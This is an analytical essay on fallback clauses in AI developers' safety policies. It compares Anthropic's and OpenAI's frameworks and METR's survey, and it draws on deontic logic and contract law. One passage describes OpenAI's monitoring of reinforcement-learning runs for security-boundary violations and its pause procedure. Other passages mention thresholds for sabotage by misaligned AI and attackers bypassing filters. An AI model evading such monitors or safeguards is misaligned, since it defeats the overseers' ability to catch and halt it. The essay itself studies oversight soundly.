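# Fallback obligations in AI developers' safety commitments

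## What is a fallback commitment, and why do AI developers make them?

A fallback commitment is a promise to do X or, failing that, Y. X is the primary duty, and Y is the fallback, which falls due if X does not happen. For example, a builder might promise to finish a house by June or else pay the owner's rent until the work ends, and would be in open breach if they did neither.

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, make many of their safety promises in this form. Several of them, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, publish a frontier safety policy, which sets out how the company will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Broadly, the developer promises to have protections ready before a model becomes dangerous. If the protections are late, it promises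 to pause, restrict the release, explain itself or let a higher body decide.

The promises are conditional because nobody can say in advance what a new model will be able to do. More computation improves models' overall performance fairly predictably, but particular skills, including dangerous ones, appear without warning. In *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit* (2023), Anthropic's chief executive compared this to a car industry in which any new car might unexpectedly have a rocket booster.

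Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities, for example with a set of virology questions or an experiment in which people attempt a task with and without the model's help. They compare the results with a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that requires stronger safeguards. Safeguards are measures against a model's misuse, theft or misbehavior. Some control what users can get out of the model, such as filters, monitoring and training the model to refuse. Others protect the model's weights, the numbers that make it up, because a thief who has the weights can train the refusals away.

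### Two conditionals in one promise

Holden Karnofsky gave these promises their usual name in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). "If-then" suggests a single conditional, but the full promise has two:

- If a model can do C, safeguards S must be in place.
- If S is not in place, the developer owes the fallback.

In Karnofsky's definition, the fallback is that the developer will, if needed, delay deployment or development until the safeguards can be in place. This is the most important part of the definition, because a developer that finds capability C when it already has safeguards S loses little by keeping its word. The commitment is hard to keep when C arrives before S is ready.

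A trigger is the fact or finding that brings a duty into force. A fact about the model triggers the safeguards, whereas the fallback applies when the developer is behind on its own preparations. Under a purely voluntary policy, the developer normally judges whether either trigger has been met.

### The ladder, on one example

METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, started this line of policy in 2023 under its earlier name, ARC Evals. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) used biological weapons as an example, and Karnofsky later analyzed the same example. The capability C is the ability to guide a novice through making such a weapon. Karnofsky suggested quantifying this as advice that would give more than a 10 percent chance of success to a malicious person with a college education, no deep expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months.

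METR proposed two safeguards for such a model, each with its own fallback. The developer must make sure that no user can get help with weapons from the model; if it cannot, it must not deploy the model, even inside the company. The developer must also have security strong enough to stop malicious actors from stealing the weights; otherwise, it must secure them as well as it can and build no more models with that capability until its security is sufficient. Under Karnofsky's stricter version, a developer that cannot protect such a model from theft should not even store it.

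Anthropic (2023) wrote out a fuller ladder in version 1.0 of its RSP. Applied to the weapons example, it runs like this:

1. The developer tests the model at set intervals. If there are no warning signs, it carries on until the next test.
2. The model sets off a warning, and the security measures for the next level already exist. The developer activates them and continues training.
3. The model sets off a warning, and the measures do not exist. The developer pauses training and studies the risk. If the test proves too cautious, the developer writes a better one and amends the policy before it resumes. If the model really is close to the threshold, training waits for the measures.
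4. The model has already passed the threshold during training. The developer locks down the weights at once, and its chief executive and security chief meet to decide whether to delete them.
5. A model already on sale proves more capable than the tests had shown. The developer stops supplying new customers and reviews existing uses for serious risks.

The fallback becomes more demanding up to the fourth step and less demanding after that. Anthropic expected that it would rarely have to withdraw a model from existing customers. In an emergency, it planned to add only the safeguards it needed to keep serving them.

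Most of these steps depend on catching the model before it reaches the threshold, and Anthropic designed its testing schedule to make that likely. It promised a test after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure of training computation that also counts improvements in method, and aimed to set the warning level a factor of six below the threshold. A model that just misses the warning level at one test can grow at most fourfold by the next, which still leaves it below the threshold. If the estimates are right, the pause then begins before the model is dangerous.

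Whether they are right depends on tests that are hard to interpret. The ideal experiment would ask novices to make a real weapon, with and without the model, and nobody can run it. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, came about as close as is practical. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks in a working lab to attempt harmless tasks that model the steps of building a virus. All had the internet, and half also had leading models from mid-2025, without safety classifiers. In the AI group, 5.2 percent completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6 percent in the other group. The AI group got further through the intermediate steps, and a pooled estimate made after the fact put its advantage at about 1.4 times on a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Because only nine people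 finished the sequence, the trial could rule out a very large effect but not a doubling.

Results were very different for tasks done at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, and did better than experts on three of the four task sets that had an expert comparison. Both studies used models of roughly the same generation. These results could have triggered safeguards under a policy based on success on written problems, but probably not under one based on success at the bench.

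Developers have often responded to this doubt with caution. According to AAP's press release *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, several companies released models with heightened safeguards in 2025 because testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices. The example is no longer hypothetical. In 2026 Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that its model Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. Developers also test beyond that point. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes OpenAI's account of an exploratory test of how much of a simulated laboratory workflow GPT-6.2 Astra can carry out on its own.

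### Six kinds of fallback

Pausing is the fallback that gets the most attention, but a promise can put other things in its place.

- Stop: the developer pauses training, internal use or release until the safeguards are ready.
- Use a substitute safeguard: the developer puts another protection where the missing one should be, for instance by admitting only vetted users.
- Explain: the developer departs from the primary duty and gives its reasons, usually in public.
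- Pay: the firm hands over money instead of performing, an option more familiar from labor and environmental rules than from AI policies.
- Refer the decision: someone else, such as a board or a government, decides what happens next.
- Relax the requirement: the developer lowers its own standard in circumstances that the policy describes, under what is usually called an escape clause.

In practice, fallback clauses relax some requirements and add others. METR's proposal let a developer keep scaling up if other companies' models already posed unacceptable risks and the developer had exhausted every other way to prevent them. It would then have to tell its employees, its board and the state authorities that its own work was no longer safe, and keep pressing for limits on everyone, including itself. Anthropic's first policy had a narrower clause, which allowed a "substantial loosening" only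 in consultation with governments and in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent.

"Fallback" also has a product meaning unrelated to promises. In Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), a "fallback" happens when the system switches a user with a biology question to a less capable model. Here, that counts as a safeguard, part of S.

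### Where the form came from

Anthropic's first RSP took effect on September 19, 2023, and credited the framework that METR and the researcher Paul Christiano were developing. A week later, METR published its general proposal, which called for every such policy to cover limits, protections, evaluation, response and accountability. The fallback comes under "response", where METR asked whether the developer was prepared to pause if it could not improve its protections quickly. In 2023, Anthropic promised to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever its models outran its safety procedures, but it later withdrew its promise to do so unilaterally.

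Governments took up the idea in May 2024, when sixteen companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and China's Zhipu.ai, signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company agreed to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, to explain how it would keep risks below them, and to say what it would do if a model reached them. They also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risks below the thresholds.

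That is an explicit stop fallback, though the companies choose the thresholds and assess the remaining risk themselves. The same text also contains an explain fallback. The signatories' approaches "may evolve", and the companies promise to publish any changes and their reasons. This could mean only that a company may change its methods while still keeping its promise not to deploy, or that it may revise nearly anything as long as it explains why.

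Karnofsky's paper followed in September 2024. It supplied the name and a long worked example, and it treated the existing policies as experiments that might look ill-conceived after a year or two of learning. By December 2025, twenty companies had joined the Seoul commitments, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve with published policies. All twelve described safeguards for deployment, but only nine stated conditions for halting deployment and only eight for halting development.

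### The reasons for it

People with different views of AI risk came together around the argument that this form of commitment delays the burden until there is evidence of danger. Those who expect dangerous capabilities soon and those who think them remote or imaginary can sign the same text, since the second group expects to do little more than testing. In *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, a talk by METR's policy director, Painter (2025) said that if the skeptics are right, the policy never requires anything of them.

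Some people who wanted an immediate halt were less pleased. In October 2023, after complaints from readers, METR revised its proposal to avoid implying that conditional pauses were a good substitute for an immediate pause, if the world could reliably achieve one. The argument also depends heavily on the tests, which could miss a danger and never trigger the obligations, or give constant false alarms and trigger them needlessly. Putting off the burden can also mean facing it all at once. Painter described a company of about thirty people that might have to stop its research and assign its whole staff to security to meet the standard its models required.

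Another argument for fallback commitments is that they make a company prepare. Amodei said that missing a deadline under the RSP would directly affect Anthropic's ability to train models and ship products on time, and that its security and safety teams had greatly increased hiring as a result. Anthropic's 2023 announcement presented the possible pause as an incentive to solve safety problems in order to "unlock further scaling", and the company promised to manage its finances so that it could afford one. Painter, from outside, had seen managers stop treating safety work as good publicity and staff it properly once they saw that missing safeguards could hold up the next model. This is testimony from people who designed or adopted such policies, and none of it compares companies with and without them. The mechanism is still plausible, and it depends entirely on the fallback, because safeguards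 become urgent when their absence would stop something the company wants.

METR and Amodei also described voluntary policies as a trial run for binding rules, not a replacement for them. Karnofsky outlined how company policies could lead to industry standards and outside audits, and then to law. He warned that voluntary promises would not, in the long run, stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities. Lawmakers have copied at least part of the design of these policies. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large frontier developers to publish and comply with a framework that covers capability thresholds.

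The argument about preparation depends more than the others on how a policy words its fallback. If a developer must halt when its safeguards aren't ready, it has reason to finish them early. But if it may publish an explanation instead, or go ahead because a rival has, it can finish them late and still claim to have kept its commitment. Without any fallback, though, a company that falls behind must either comply in full or openly break its promise, and a company that foresees this may promise less to begin with. It is unclear whether naming a fallback makes a developer more or less likely to meet its original commitment.

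## What do AI developers' policies now require when safeguards are not ready?

If a model becomes dangerous before its safeguards are ready, OpenAI's policy still requires the company to hold back the release and, at the highest level of danger, to stop development. Anthropic dropped its general version of that rule in February 2026. It now promises to maintain certain protections whatever its rivals do, and to publish regular reports on the remaining risk. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by the risks that other developers already pose, its Board and a separate trust must approve the report containing that argument. When METR compared policies in December 2025, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft had conditions for halting both release and development, while Amazon and xAI had them only for release.

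### The texts and their dates

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on July 8. This was the fifth version issued since February 24, so individual clauses can go out of date within weeks.

OpenAI has two documents. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025), version 2, dated April 15, 2025, is the company's voluntary policy. The *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets California's frontier AI law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models. When OpenAI (2026) published the latter on May 28, it described the Preparedness Framework as still "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

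Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on August 18 that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. On September 28, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was still "working on a framework to codify these practices", though it is unclear whether this is the same document. No new version of the Preparedness Framework had come to light by early December, so version 2 still appears to apply. OpenAI had expected to update it before any of its models reached Critical, the top danger level, but OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) placed a model at that level for the first time, apparently under version 2.

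The table compares the three documents on the points that matter for a fallback.

| | Anthropic: Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 | OpenAI: Preparedness Framework 2 | OpenAI: Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A model passes a threshold for known or novel chemical or biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned AI, or automated research | A model reaches High or Critical capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement | A model reaches a new risk tier, for example in cyberattacks, weapons or loss of control |
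| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The chief executive or a delegate, on the advice of a Safety Advisory Group | As in the Preparedness Framework; the Irish subsidiary's board oversees risk for EU purposes |
| Primary duty | Keep current protections or better ones; publish a Risk Report every three to six months | High: sufficient safeguards before release. Critical: during development too | Bring the remaining risk down to acceptable levels |
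| Fallback | Disclose the remaining risk and justify it; delay only in certain situations that depend on rivals | High: no release. Critical: halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | No release until further measures reduce the risk |
| Who may waive or amend | The Board amends the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust | The chief executive may accept remaining risk and approve amendments; the Board may reverse decisions | OpenAI's legal department runs the update process; material changes go to two boards for oversight |

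### Stopping a release and stopping training

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model that can help someone with basic technical training make a known biological weapon has High capability. OpenAI must protect such a model with strong security while developing it, and must not release it until safeguards against misuse "sufficiently minimize" the risk. If those safeguards are not ready, OpenAI may still train the model and use it internally as long as its security is good enough.

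The rules for High capability differ by subject. A model with High cyber capability also needs safeguards against its own misbehavior before OpenAI uses it internally on a large scale. For High capability in AI self-improvement, the framework requires only security controls. That level means, roughly, that the model helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a good mid-career engineering assistant would.

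The rule changes at the Critical level, which a model reaches in biology if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can engineer a biological weapon from start to finish without human help. OpenAI then has to "halt further development" until it has "specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard". On a literal reading, the halt ends once OpenAI has decided what the safeguards should be, possibly long before it has built them. A separate rule then requires sufficient safeguards during development, but it has no fallback of its own. It is also unclear whether the halt covers only the model in question or all work on more capable ones.

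How much the framework requires depends largely on the phrase "sufficiently minimize". OpenAI lists possible safeguards and ways of testing them, but warns against treating the list as a definitive checklist. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a review posted soon after the framework appeared, Zach Stein-Perlman welcomed the framework's attention to misaligned models inside the company. But he objected that the sections on safeguards generally set no level of assurance, and concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". This criticism is fair, because although OpenAI must set an efficacy threshold for each safeguard, it chooses the threshold case by case and the framework sets no minimum.

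The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, reviews the safeguards and can recommend deployment, ask for more testing, or, if it finds the protection insufficient, propose other conditions or stronger safeguards. The fallback for a High model could therefore be a narrower release, such as one limited to vetted users. The group must also "strive" to keep its recommendations as targeted and non-disruptive as possible, which favors the mildest remedy that would work.

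The Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI wrote for regulators, has a simpler rule. If the remaining risk is above acceptable levels, OpenAI does not deploy the model unless additional measures reduce the risk sufficiently. The document covers single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, while the Preparedness Framework covers death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Its top tier for cyberattacks repeats the Preparedness Framework's definition of Critical capability almost word for word but omits the instruction to halt development, so OpenAI's strictest fallback is only in its voluntary policy. The Frontier Governance Framework implies that continued development and internal use also require acceptable risk, but withholding deployment is the only consequence it spells out.

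OpenAI has also added working rules outside both frameworks. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes new monitoring for reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful behavior. OpenAI requires this monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as one called Sol uses tools in such training or in an evaluation. If the system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

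This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. Under the Preparedness Framework, by contrast, someone must first determine that the model has reached a threshold, although in practice OpenAI has treated models as past a threshold when it could not rule this out. OpenAI's September guidelines would make structured safety documentation a condition for continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, whatever the model's measured capabilities. The full version of this documentation would be a comprehensive safety case like those used in aviation or nuclear power, which OpenAI describes as an aspiration for now.

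### How other developers' clauses compare

METR's December 2025 comparison lists the provisions in each of the twelve published policies, with excerpts. The table covers the policies that the large developers other than Anthropic and OpenAI had at that time.

| Developer | Trigger | Conditions for halting release | Conditions for halting development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind (version 3.0) | A "Critical Capability Level", at which a model without mitigations may pose a heightened risk of severe harm | Yes | Yes |
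| Meta | The model would "uniquely enable" a scenario that could end in catastrophe | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | A rating of the model's capability as low, medium, high or critical risk | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon | Evaluations show that the model has crossed a Critical Capability Threshold | Yes | No |
| xAI | Quantitative thresholds for malicious use and loss of control | Yes | No |

Six of the twelve policies had conditions for halting both release and development: those of Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Amazon, Naver and xAI had conditions only for release, Magic and NVIDIA had them only for development, and Cohere had neither. But METR reviewed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, and version 3.4 requires the company to delay development and release only in a few situations that depend on its competitors.

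A count of this kind shows whether a clause exists, not how strong it is. Meta and xAI both get a "yes" for release. Meta writes that "we will stop development" if a model reaches the critical threshold and Meta cannot mitigate the risk, whereas xAI introduces its thresholds and procedures as ones that it "may utilize". Even Meta's commitment applies only if Meta concludes both that the model has reached the threshold and that no mitigation would work, so development would continue if Meta were optimistic about mitigation.

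METR's other counts show a weakness in the triggers. Only seven of the twelve policies included an intention to test models in a way that avoids underestimating their abilities, for instance by working hard to draw them out fully. METR recorded no such intention for Magic, Naver, NVIDIA or xAI, though all four had some condition for halting.

The triggers also use different baselines. OpenAI asks how much a model helps compared with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind compares expected harm with a world without generative AI. Meta asks whether the model would "uniquely" enable an attack. If a rival's freely available model already gave the same dangerous help, OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's triggers would still apply because their baselines would stay the same, but Meta could argue that its own model no longer enables anything unique.

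The policies set more similar thresholds for helping a person with a science degree make a known weapon. In Microsoft's policy, as excerpted by METR, meaningful help to such a person is rated "high", one level below the top, and OpenAI's High level is similar. In Anthropic's current policy, significant help to such a person is the lower of two weapons thresholds. The policies differ more in what the company must do once a model reaches the threshold.

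### What Anthropic promises in place of a general stop

For each capability threshold, Anthropic now publishes two sets of protections. One is its own plan, which it expects to carry out regardless of what other companies do. The other is stricter recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic uses the recommendations to guide its planning and lobbying, but it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

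The firmest part of the company's own plan concerns known chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic will maintain or improve what it calls its ASL-3 protections, after the AI Safety Levels in its earlier policies. These include:

- filters at least as robust as its first "Constitutional Classifiers", which screen for dangerous content
- controlled exemptions from the filters for trusted users
- attack exercises, rewards for people who report weaknesses, and intelligence on threats
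- security controls.

The specifics may change, but Anthropic promises that the replacements will be at least as robust.

Anthropic's promise covers the protections themselves, not whether they succeed. The matching recommendation is that a developer make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing its model. Anthropic expects to meet that standard continuously but does not guarantee it, because attackers keep adapting. If someone bypassed the filters in a way Anthropic could not fix, the company might fall short of the recommendation while still keeping its own promise. No general rule would then require it to withdraw the model.

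The gap between Anthropic's own plan and the recommended industry standard widens as the danger grows. For novel weapons, the standard would probably require enough security to defeat well-resourced attackers, roughly the fourth level on a scale devised by the research organization RAND. Anthropic itself plans to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use, identify the most worrying routes to such a weapon, and share the results with policymakers.

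A model passes the highest threshold, automated research, if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times their cost. Anthropic also counts the threshold as passed if two years of AI progress happen in one, plausibly because of automation, in a way that seems likely to lead to further acceleration. For example, if training computation and the efficiency of methods each normally triple in a year, effective scale grows ninefold a year, and at the doubled rate it would grow about 81-fold.

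In July, Anthropic resolved an ambiguity by choosing a narrower reading of the threshold, under which it has not been passed if progress stays steady, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. This matters because the mandatory outside review of Risk Reports and the main remaining promises to delay apply only to models past the threshold.

Anthropic's plan for that stage includes ambitious security research, comprehensive logging of its AI development, and systematic tests of its models' behavior. Anthropic writes that it "will" do these things, but the list summarizes other parts of the policy and related documents, including the Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals Anthropic describes as "not hard commitments". Some of the items may therefore be goals that the company can miss as long as it reports missing them. Anthropic also promises to "strive to avoid" making the goals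 easier simply because it cannot reach them.

### Risk Reports and the marginal-risk rule

Anthropic's policy now relies on the Risk Report for much of what a pause used to do. Anthropic must publish one every three to six months. Each report covers all the company's publicly deployed models, plus internal ones that pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than models in earlier reports. Anthropic must estimate the risk that remains after safeguards, discuss whether it believes it has passed any of the thresholds, and explain whether the benefits justify the risk. It must also account for noteworthy changes to its safeguards since the previous report and, where relevant, discuss whether it meets its own recommendations for the industry.

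Under these duties, Anthropic might have to announce that a model has passed a threshold and that its safeguards fall short of what it recommends to everyone else. It could still proceed if its leaders judged the risk worth taking. The fallback is an explanation, which Anthropic can give after making the decision. Reports do not accompany each release, but Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analyzed in public. For an internal model with significantly greater risks, it must publish the analysis within 30 days of recognizing those risks.

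Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, approve the Risk Report and make the final decision on development and deployment. They then inform the Board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that Anthropic set up to help keep it to its public mission. If marginal risk plays a "major role" in a decision to go ahead, the Board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the Risk Report. Anthropic defines a marginal-risk argument as one that its own systems add relatively little risk, given the risks that other AI systems unavoidably pose.

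A lighter requirement applies when Anthropic judges the industry-wide risk to be high and relies even "partly" on marginal risk. In the report, Anthropic must then compare its models and safeguards with those of competitors, explain how the comparison affected the decision, set out any benefits of continuing, and describe what it has done to warn the public and press for regulation.

This rule is a real constraint because it stops management from using the most tempting excuse on its own authority. But whether it applies depends on how management presents the case. If the chief executive argues that the absolute risk is low, or that the benefits justify it, the ordinary procedure applies. Anthropic does not define a "major role", and the Responsible Scaling Officer decides how to interpret the policy. Approval also applies to the Risk Report, which may not coincide with the release of a particular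 model, and Anthropic states no procedure for what happens if the Board or the Trust refuses.

Several other provisions make it harder to disguise a marginal-risk argument. Anthropic has to acknowledge significant absolute risks even if its own contribution is small. At least 200 employees see the unredacted report, and staff can report suspected violations anonymously. The Trust can request an outside review at any time. Otherwise, one is required only if a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version omits information an outside safety researcher would need to judge the overall risk. The reviewers can publish their disagreement with Anthropic's reasoning but cannot block a release, and their comments may arrive after the Board and the Trust have finished their own review.

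### Who can release the company from its promise

None of these policies gives an outsider the final say over whether safeguards are adequate. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision and may accept whatever risk remains. The same leadership appoints the Safety Advisory Group's members to one-year terms and can decide without the group's participation, which OpenAI makes explicit by saying the group has no power to "filibuster". The Board can reverse a decision, but a release does not need the Board's approval in advance.

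OpenAI's leaders can also lower the required safeguards, on certain conditions, after a rival releases a comparably dangerous model with weaker safeguards. Even if they don't formally lower them, a rival's release can affect the outcome, because the Safety Advisory Group considers the risk from other companies' models when it judges whether OpenAI's safeguards are sufficient. Anthropic requires approval from its Board and Trust when this kind of reasoning about competitors plays a major role. OpenAI requires no special vote, but it must publicly acknowledge any formal adjustment to its safeguards.

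A developer can also avoid a required halt by amending its policy. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the Board approves them after consulting the Trust. Anthropic must publish the new text by the day it takes effect. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework allows up to 30 days after a material update to publish the changes and the reasons for them, so a new rule could be in force for a month before the public learns of it. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed amendments to the Preparedness Framework, and the chief executive or a delegate decides whether to adopt them, as with a release. Unless OpenAI's Board stepped in, the chief executive or delegate could therefore end a halt by accepting the remaining risk or by changing the rule that required it.

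## Does using the fallback keep the promise or break it?

A promise to "do X, or if not, then Y" can be read in two ways. On the choice reading, the developer promises "X or Y", so it complies in full if it does Y. On the repair reading, the developer owes X, and comes to owe Y only because it has failed to do X. Doing Y makes up for that failure, but the developer still hasn't complied.

A builder promises to finish a house by June or else pay the owner's rent, then misses the deadline and pays rent until September. The builder has kept the contract if it offered a choice between finishing by June and paying rent, but has broken it if the rent was compensation for finishing late. The owner gets the same money either way, but has grounds for complaint only in the second case.

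For many stop fallbacks in AI policies, it hardly matters whether using the fallback keeps the promise or breaks it. If OpenAI holds back a High-capability model because its safeguards are not ready, it has not broken its promise, since withholding the model protects the public from misuse at least as well as the safeguards would. Under METR's fallback for weak security, the developer would build no more such models, but a thief could still take the one it had, so that fallback is a repair for a broken promise. The distinction matters most when the fallback is an explanation, because explaining does not reduce the danger.

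### Chisholm's puzzle

In philosophy, a contrary-to-duty obligation is a duty that applies only when someone neglects another duty. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* gives the example of a library rule that you must return books by the due date, but if you don't, you must pay a fine. Such rules are easy to understand but hard to write down in logic. Roderick Chisholm showed this in 1963 with four sentences, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Bit More on Chisholm's Paradox* translates into symbols. In these symbols, O means "it ought to be that", g means "Jones goes to help his neighbors", and t means "Jones tells them he is coming".

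1. Jones ought to go: O(g)
2. It ought to be that if Jones goes, he tells them he is coming: O(g → t)
3. If Jones doesn't go, he ought not to tell them he is coming: ¬g → O(¬t)
4. Jones doesn't go: ¬g

The story makes sense, and none of its sentences seems to repeat another. But sentences 1 and 2 imply that Jones ought to tell his neighbors he is coming, while 3 and 4 imply that he ought not to. This is a contradiction in standard deontic logic, the textbook system for reasoning about duties, because the system interprets "ought" as "true in every ideal world", and Jones can't both tell them and not tell them in the same world.

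Rewriting sentence 3 in the same form as sentence 2, as O(¬g → ¬t), removes the contradiction but makes the sentence trivially true. Jones goes in every ideal world, so any statement about what happens if he doesn't go is true there, including "If he doesn't go, he burns their house down." Considering only ideal worlds therefore gives us no way to distinguish a good fallback from a terrible one.

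The encyclopedia's own version of the puzzle shows another fault in standard deontic logic. Suppose you promise on Monday to help a friend on Friday, and you ought to apologize on Saturday if you don't help. When you break the promise, the logic implies that you ought to keep it and also apologize for not keeping it. By the same reasoning, a developer that fails to have its safeguards ready ought to have them ready and also report that they are missing.

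Carmo and Jones proposed in 2002 to separate ideal obligations from actual ones. Your ideal obligation is to keep the promise, and your actual obligation is to apologize. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that "ought" doesn't seem to have two meanings here, and that the two obligations apply at different times. The objection is persuasive for Friday's promise, which nobody can keep on Saturday. It is less helpful for a continuing duty, such as maintaining a safeguard, because the developer could still go back to doing what it promised.

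### A ranking instead of a plain "or"

Governatori and Rotolo (2006), in *Logic of Violations*, built the order of preference into the promise itself. In classical logic, "X, or if not X, then Y" means exactly the same as "X or Y", so the formula cannot distinguish a repair from a choice. They introduced an operator, written ⊗, for which the order matters. X ⊗ Y means that X is the duty and that Y compensates for a violation of X. There are then three possible results:

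- ideal: X happens
- sub-ideal: X doesn't happen, but Y does
- non-ideal: neither happens, which is an open breach.

Chisholm's first and third sentences combine into g ⊗ ¬t, meaning that Jones ought to go and, if he doesn't, ought not to say he is coming. Once he has stayed at home, keeping quiet is sub-ideal because it meets only the fallback obligation, and announcing a visit is non-ideal because it meets neither obligation. He therefore ought to keep quiet, and no contradiction follows.

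Doing the fallback, Y, doesn't cancel the original duty to do X. Governatori and Rotolo remark that it would be odd for a violation to abolish the duty it violates. But they regard someone who does Y instead as having complied in a lesser, exceptional way. Their logic classifies the failure to do X as a violation but doesn't determine how much blame it deserves.

A promise to do X, or else Y, is empty if Y is merely the absence of X, as in "maintain the filter, or else don't", because any outcome satisfies it. If X and Y each make up for a failure to do the other, neither has priority and the developer is free to choose between them.

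A promise can also offer a choice of ways to repair a breach. In one of Governatori and Rotolo's examples, John's mother tells him to leave a cake for guests. He eats it, and she tells him to buy another or apologize. He can choose either repair, but he never had the option of eating the cake.

Lang (2020), in *A Reduction in Violation Logic*, showed how to translate a substantial part of the system into classical modal logic, so the ranking does not depend entirely on the new operator. But no logic can determine which reading a particular text supports. Courts and legislators have had to work that out for contracts.

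### Choices and breaches in contract law

The French Civil Code, in the French Ministry of Justice's English translation, distinguishes alternative obligations from optional ones. Under Article 1307, an alternative obligation covers several acts, and the debtor is free after performing any one of them. Under Article 1308, a debtor with an optional obligation owes one particular act but may perform another instead. *Droit des obligations. Régime général*, a textbook written before the Code provided for optional obligations, explains that only one act is principally due under them.

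In either case, a debtor who does Y has performed the contract. But if an event outside the debtor's control makes X impossible before the debtor has chosen, a debtor with an alternative obligation must do Y, while one with an optional obligation owes nothing, because Y was only a substitute for X. Article 1304-2 of the Code also voids something close to the empty promise, an obligation that depends on a condition the debtor alone can choose whether to fulfill.

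English law distinguishes primary obligations from secondary ones, which arise when someone breaks a primary obligation. In the UK Supreme Court's *Cavendish Square Holding BV v Talal El Makdessi* (2015), Lord Neuberger and Lord Sumption illustrated the difference with two payment clauses. If a contract obliges a person to do something and says they will pay a fixed sum if they don't, the payment is a secondary obligation. If the contract doesn't oblige the person to act and only says they will pay if they don't, the payment is a conditional primary obligation, and a person who pays instead of acting has not breached the contract.

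The distinction matters in practice because English courts refuse to enforce penalties, and only a secondary obligation can be a penalty. A drafter could easily turn one version into the other, so judges look at a term's substance rather than its label.

Makdessi had sold shares in his business under a contract that restricted him from competing with it. If he broke the restrictions, he stood to lose part of the price. According to the UK Supreme Court's press summary, the sellers earned the price partly by observing the restrictions. On that view, withholding the money adjusted the price rather than punishing him, even though he had broken a promise. The same conduct can therefore breach one term of a contract and be an ordinary event under another.

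The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, in *The Path of the Law* (1897), thought lawyers made too much of primary duties. He held that a contractual duty at common law is only a prediction that a court will make people pay damages if they fail to perform. He advised students to look at the law from the viewpoint of a "bad man" who cares only about the consequences and sees no difference between a fine and a tax of the same amount.

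Holmes cited the English judge Coke, who thought it wrong to force a man to grant a lease he had promised, because the man had meant to choose between granting it and paying damages. Holmes allowed an exception for the relatively few cases in which a court orders someone to perform and punishes disobedience. The later article *Let Us Never Blame a Contract Breaker* develops his view into a theory that breach is not wrongful and only creates a duty to pay.

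This view doesn't transfer well to voluntary AI policies. Holmes set morals aside to describe what courts would do. Unless a law holds a developer to its published policy, a court may have nothing to enforce, and by Holmes's method the developer would then have no duty at all. Any force the promise has would have to come from the moral considerations he left out. Another difference is that damages compensate the disappointed party for what they lost. A report about a missing safeguard may be useful to the people exposed to the risk, but it doesn't compensate them.

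### Anthropic's "or"

Section 3.2 of Anthropic's RSP, version 3.4, contains a promise that depends on this distinction. When a Risk Report describes safeguards that Anthropic has or plans to introduce soon, the company will keep its future practices in line with the description "or track and report noteworthy changes and deviations", generally in later Risk Reports. Anthropic also says it "should make a strong attempt" to ensure that ongoing, rather than temporary, changes do not significantly increase risk.

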